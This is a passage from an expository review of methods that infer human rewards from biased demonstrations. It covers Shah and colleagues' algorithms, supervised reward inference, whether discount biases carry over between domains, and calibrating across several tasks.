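| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 77.7 | 7.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 89.5 | 95.6 | 79.2 |
| Algorithm 2 (no known rewards) | 86.4 | 91.9 | 86.3 |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong model. Known rewards helped with the noisy myopic agent, but with the noisy overconfident agent, whose bias is a false belief, Algorithm 1 did worse than the plain Boltzmann assumption. Shah and colleagues think Algorithm 2 sometimes does better because most of their demonstrators are close to optimal, and only Algorithm 2 exploits this.

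Using the network itself reduced the reward. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, against 86.9 percent for Algorithm 1. Even without a model of any bias, the exact planner also beat Algorithm 1 on all five noiseless biased demonstrators, for example by 87.5 to 81.0 percent on the myopic one. It did badly on four of the six noisy demonstrators, presumably because it assumed much less noise.

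Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. They think the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, though better networks could change that. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need a compromise between learning biases purely from data and assuming they are known. One such compromise would be to fix the form of a bias and measure its strength.

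The experiment also shows that a method can predict actions well and still infer rewards badly. Shah and colleagues tested each method's predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The best predictor for every demonstrator was a version of Algorithm 2 that skipped the initial training on an optimal agent. It predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 62.0 percent for Algorithm 1, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7 percent of the same actions. High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but someone choosing a method by held-out prediction would have rejected the exact planner, which inferred the best rewards.

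### From behaviour straight to rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards to output the reward directly. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network scored close to the maximum and at least matched Algorithm 1 for every type of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that the advantage comes from not having to learn a planner. If so, the disappointing results of 2019 were due more to the network used then than to the idea of calibrating on known rewards.

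They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. Some demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The learner could still infer a nearly optimal policy, because it had learned from tasks with known rewards how the wrong place related to the right one. In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrators only gestured towards the goal. An arm trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward and none for standard imitation methods.

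The method needs a lot of calibration data for difficult tasks. When the demonstrators circled around a wrong position, the score on the pick-up task was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 0.50 with 80. A person could hardly demonstrate 1,280 tasks with known rewards, though Schwarzer and colleagues found that simpler tasks needed much less data.

With unlimited training data, the inferred reward converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. This is a single estimate, not a set, so it has no coverage guarantee. The result also requires the behaviour to come from the same distribution in training and in use, so the training data must include the same biases, in the same proportions, as the behaviour seen in use.

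Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier methods that use known rewards to estimate how noisy, skilled or misinformed a person is. One is the two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues. None of the methods described here builds an ambiguity set around the bias it measures.

### Does a measured bias carry over?

All of this assumes that the bias is the same on the new task. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains.

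A calibrated learner can end up further from the truth than one that ignores the bias. Suppose the myopic person has a discount factor of 0.7 in the calibration task but 0.8 in the new one. In the new task, a late reward of 2 seems worth 1.024 to them, and the calibrated learner infers θ = 2.99. A learner that ignores the bias infers 1.19, which is slightly closer to 2. In this example, correcting for the measured bias helps only if the person's discount factor in the new task is below about 0.79.

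People's discount rates seem moderately stable over time. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, gave people the same tasks on three occasions and found that their relative positions were moderately stable. Measured stability also depends on the method. *Introducing conjoint analysis method into delayed lotteries studies* retested 22 people after three weeks. Test-retest correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59 with one method, but between −0.13 and 0.32 with another, where none was statistically significant.

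Practice could also change a bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several methods for learning human suboptimality assume that people's behaviour stays fixed. Reddy and colleagues defend this assumption for people who have practised using a system but still find it unintuitive. In their Lunar Lander study, unassisted players gave an average rating of only 3.08 out of 7 to the statement that they had improved over time.

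The evidence is weaker when the reward changes. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a systematic review, cites a study in which discount rates for money, health and holidays had an average correlation of 0.25. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports a correlation of 0.26 between discount rates from money and food questionnaires. Neither questionnaire predicted how long people waited for videos or sweets, so a learner that calibrates on hypothetical choices may learn little about real ones.

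*Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field*, a reply to critics of discounting research, argues that how someone discounts one thing does tell us something about how they discount another. It cites a review that found reliable correlations across money, food, health and drugs. Both sides can be right, since a correlation can be reliably above zero and still be too weak to correct an individual's choices. If two discount rates have a straight-line relationship with even scatter, knowing one narrows the likely range of the other by only about 3 percent at a correlation of 0.25, and by 19 percent at 0.58. Measurement error lowers these correlations, so the underlying rates may be more closely related than the measured ones.

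Sometimes a discount rate measured on one kind of reward is even misleading about the direction of a group difference on another. In *Hoarders Only Discount Consumables and Are More Patient for Money*, people with strong hoarding tendencies discounted pens and snacks more steeply than other people, but money less steeply. A learner calibrated on money would have inferred that they were the more patient group and undercorrected their choices about goods. The measured rate also depends on which rewards are being compared. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes a study of people with cocaine dependence, who discounted most steeply when choosing between money now and cocaine later, and least steeply when both options were money.

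### Calibrating on several tasks

A learner can measure how much a bias varies by calibrating on more than one task. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) does something similar with voting data from many cities. It sets aside a fifth of the cities in its training data and uses their distance from the rest to estimate how large a shift to guard against. In reward inference, the learner would compare tasks instead of cities and would have to know the reward on each one.

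Suppose the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks. Then 95 percent coverage requires 19 tasks, as with Guo's calibrated radii. The floor is the largest of their bias distances, plus an allowance for sampling error. A bias-aware set needs more tasks because its range has two ends. With K tasks, the range from the smallest to the largest discount factor contains the new task's with probability at least (K − 1)/(K + 1), so 95 percent coverage requires 39 tasks. More choices on the same tasks don't raise these probabilities.

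Even a loose range can be enough. If the strongly myopic person's discount factor ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 across the calibration tasks, we could still conclude that a three-step wait is worthwhile. But exchangeability is hard to defend when the calibration tasks are small paid choices and the new task is a decision about health or a career. Nobody knows the reward for such decisions well enough to calibrate on them instead.
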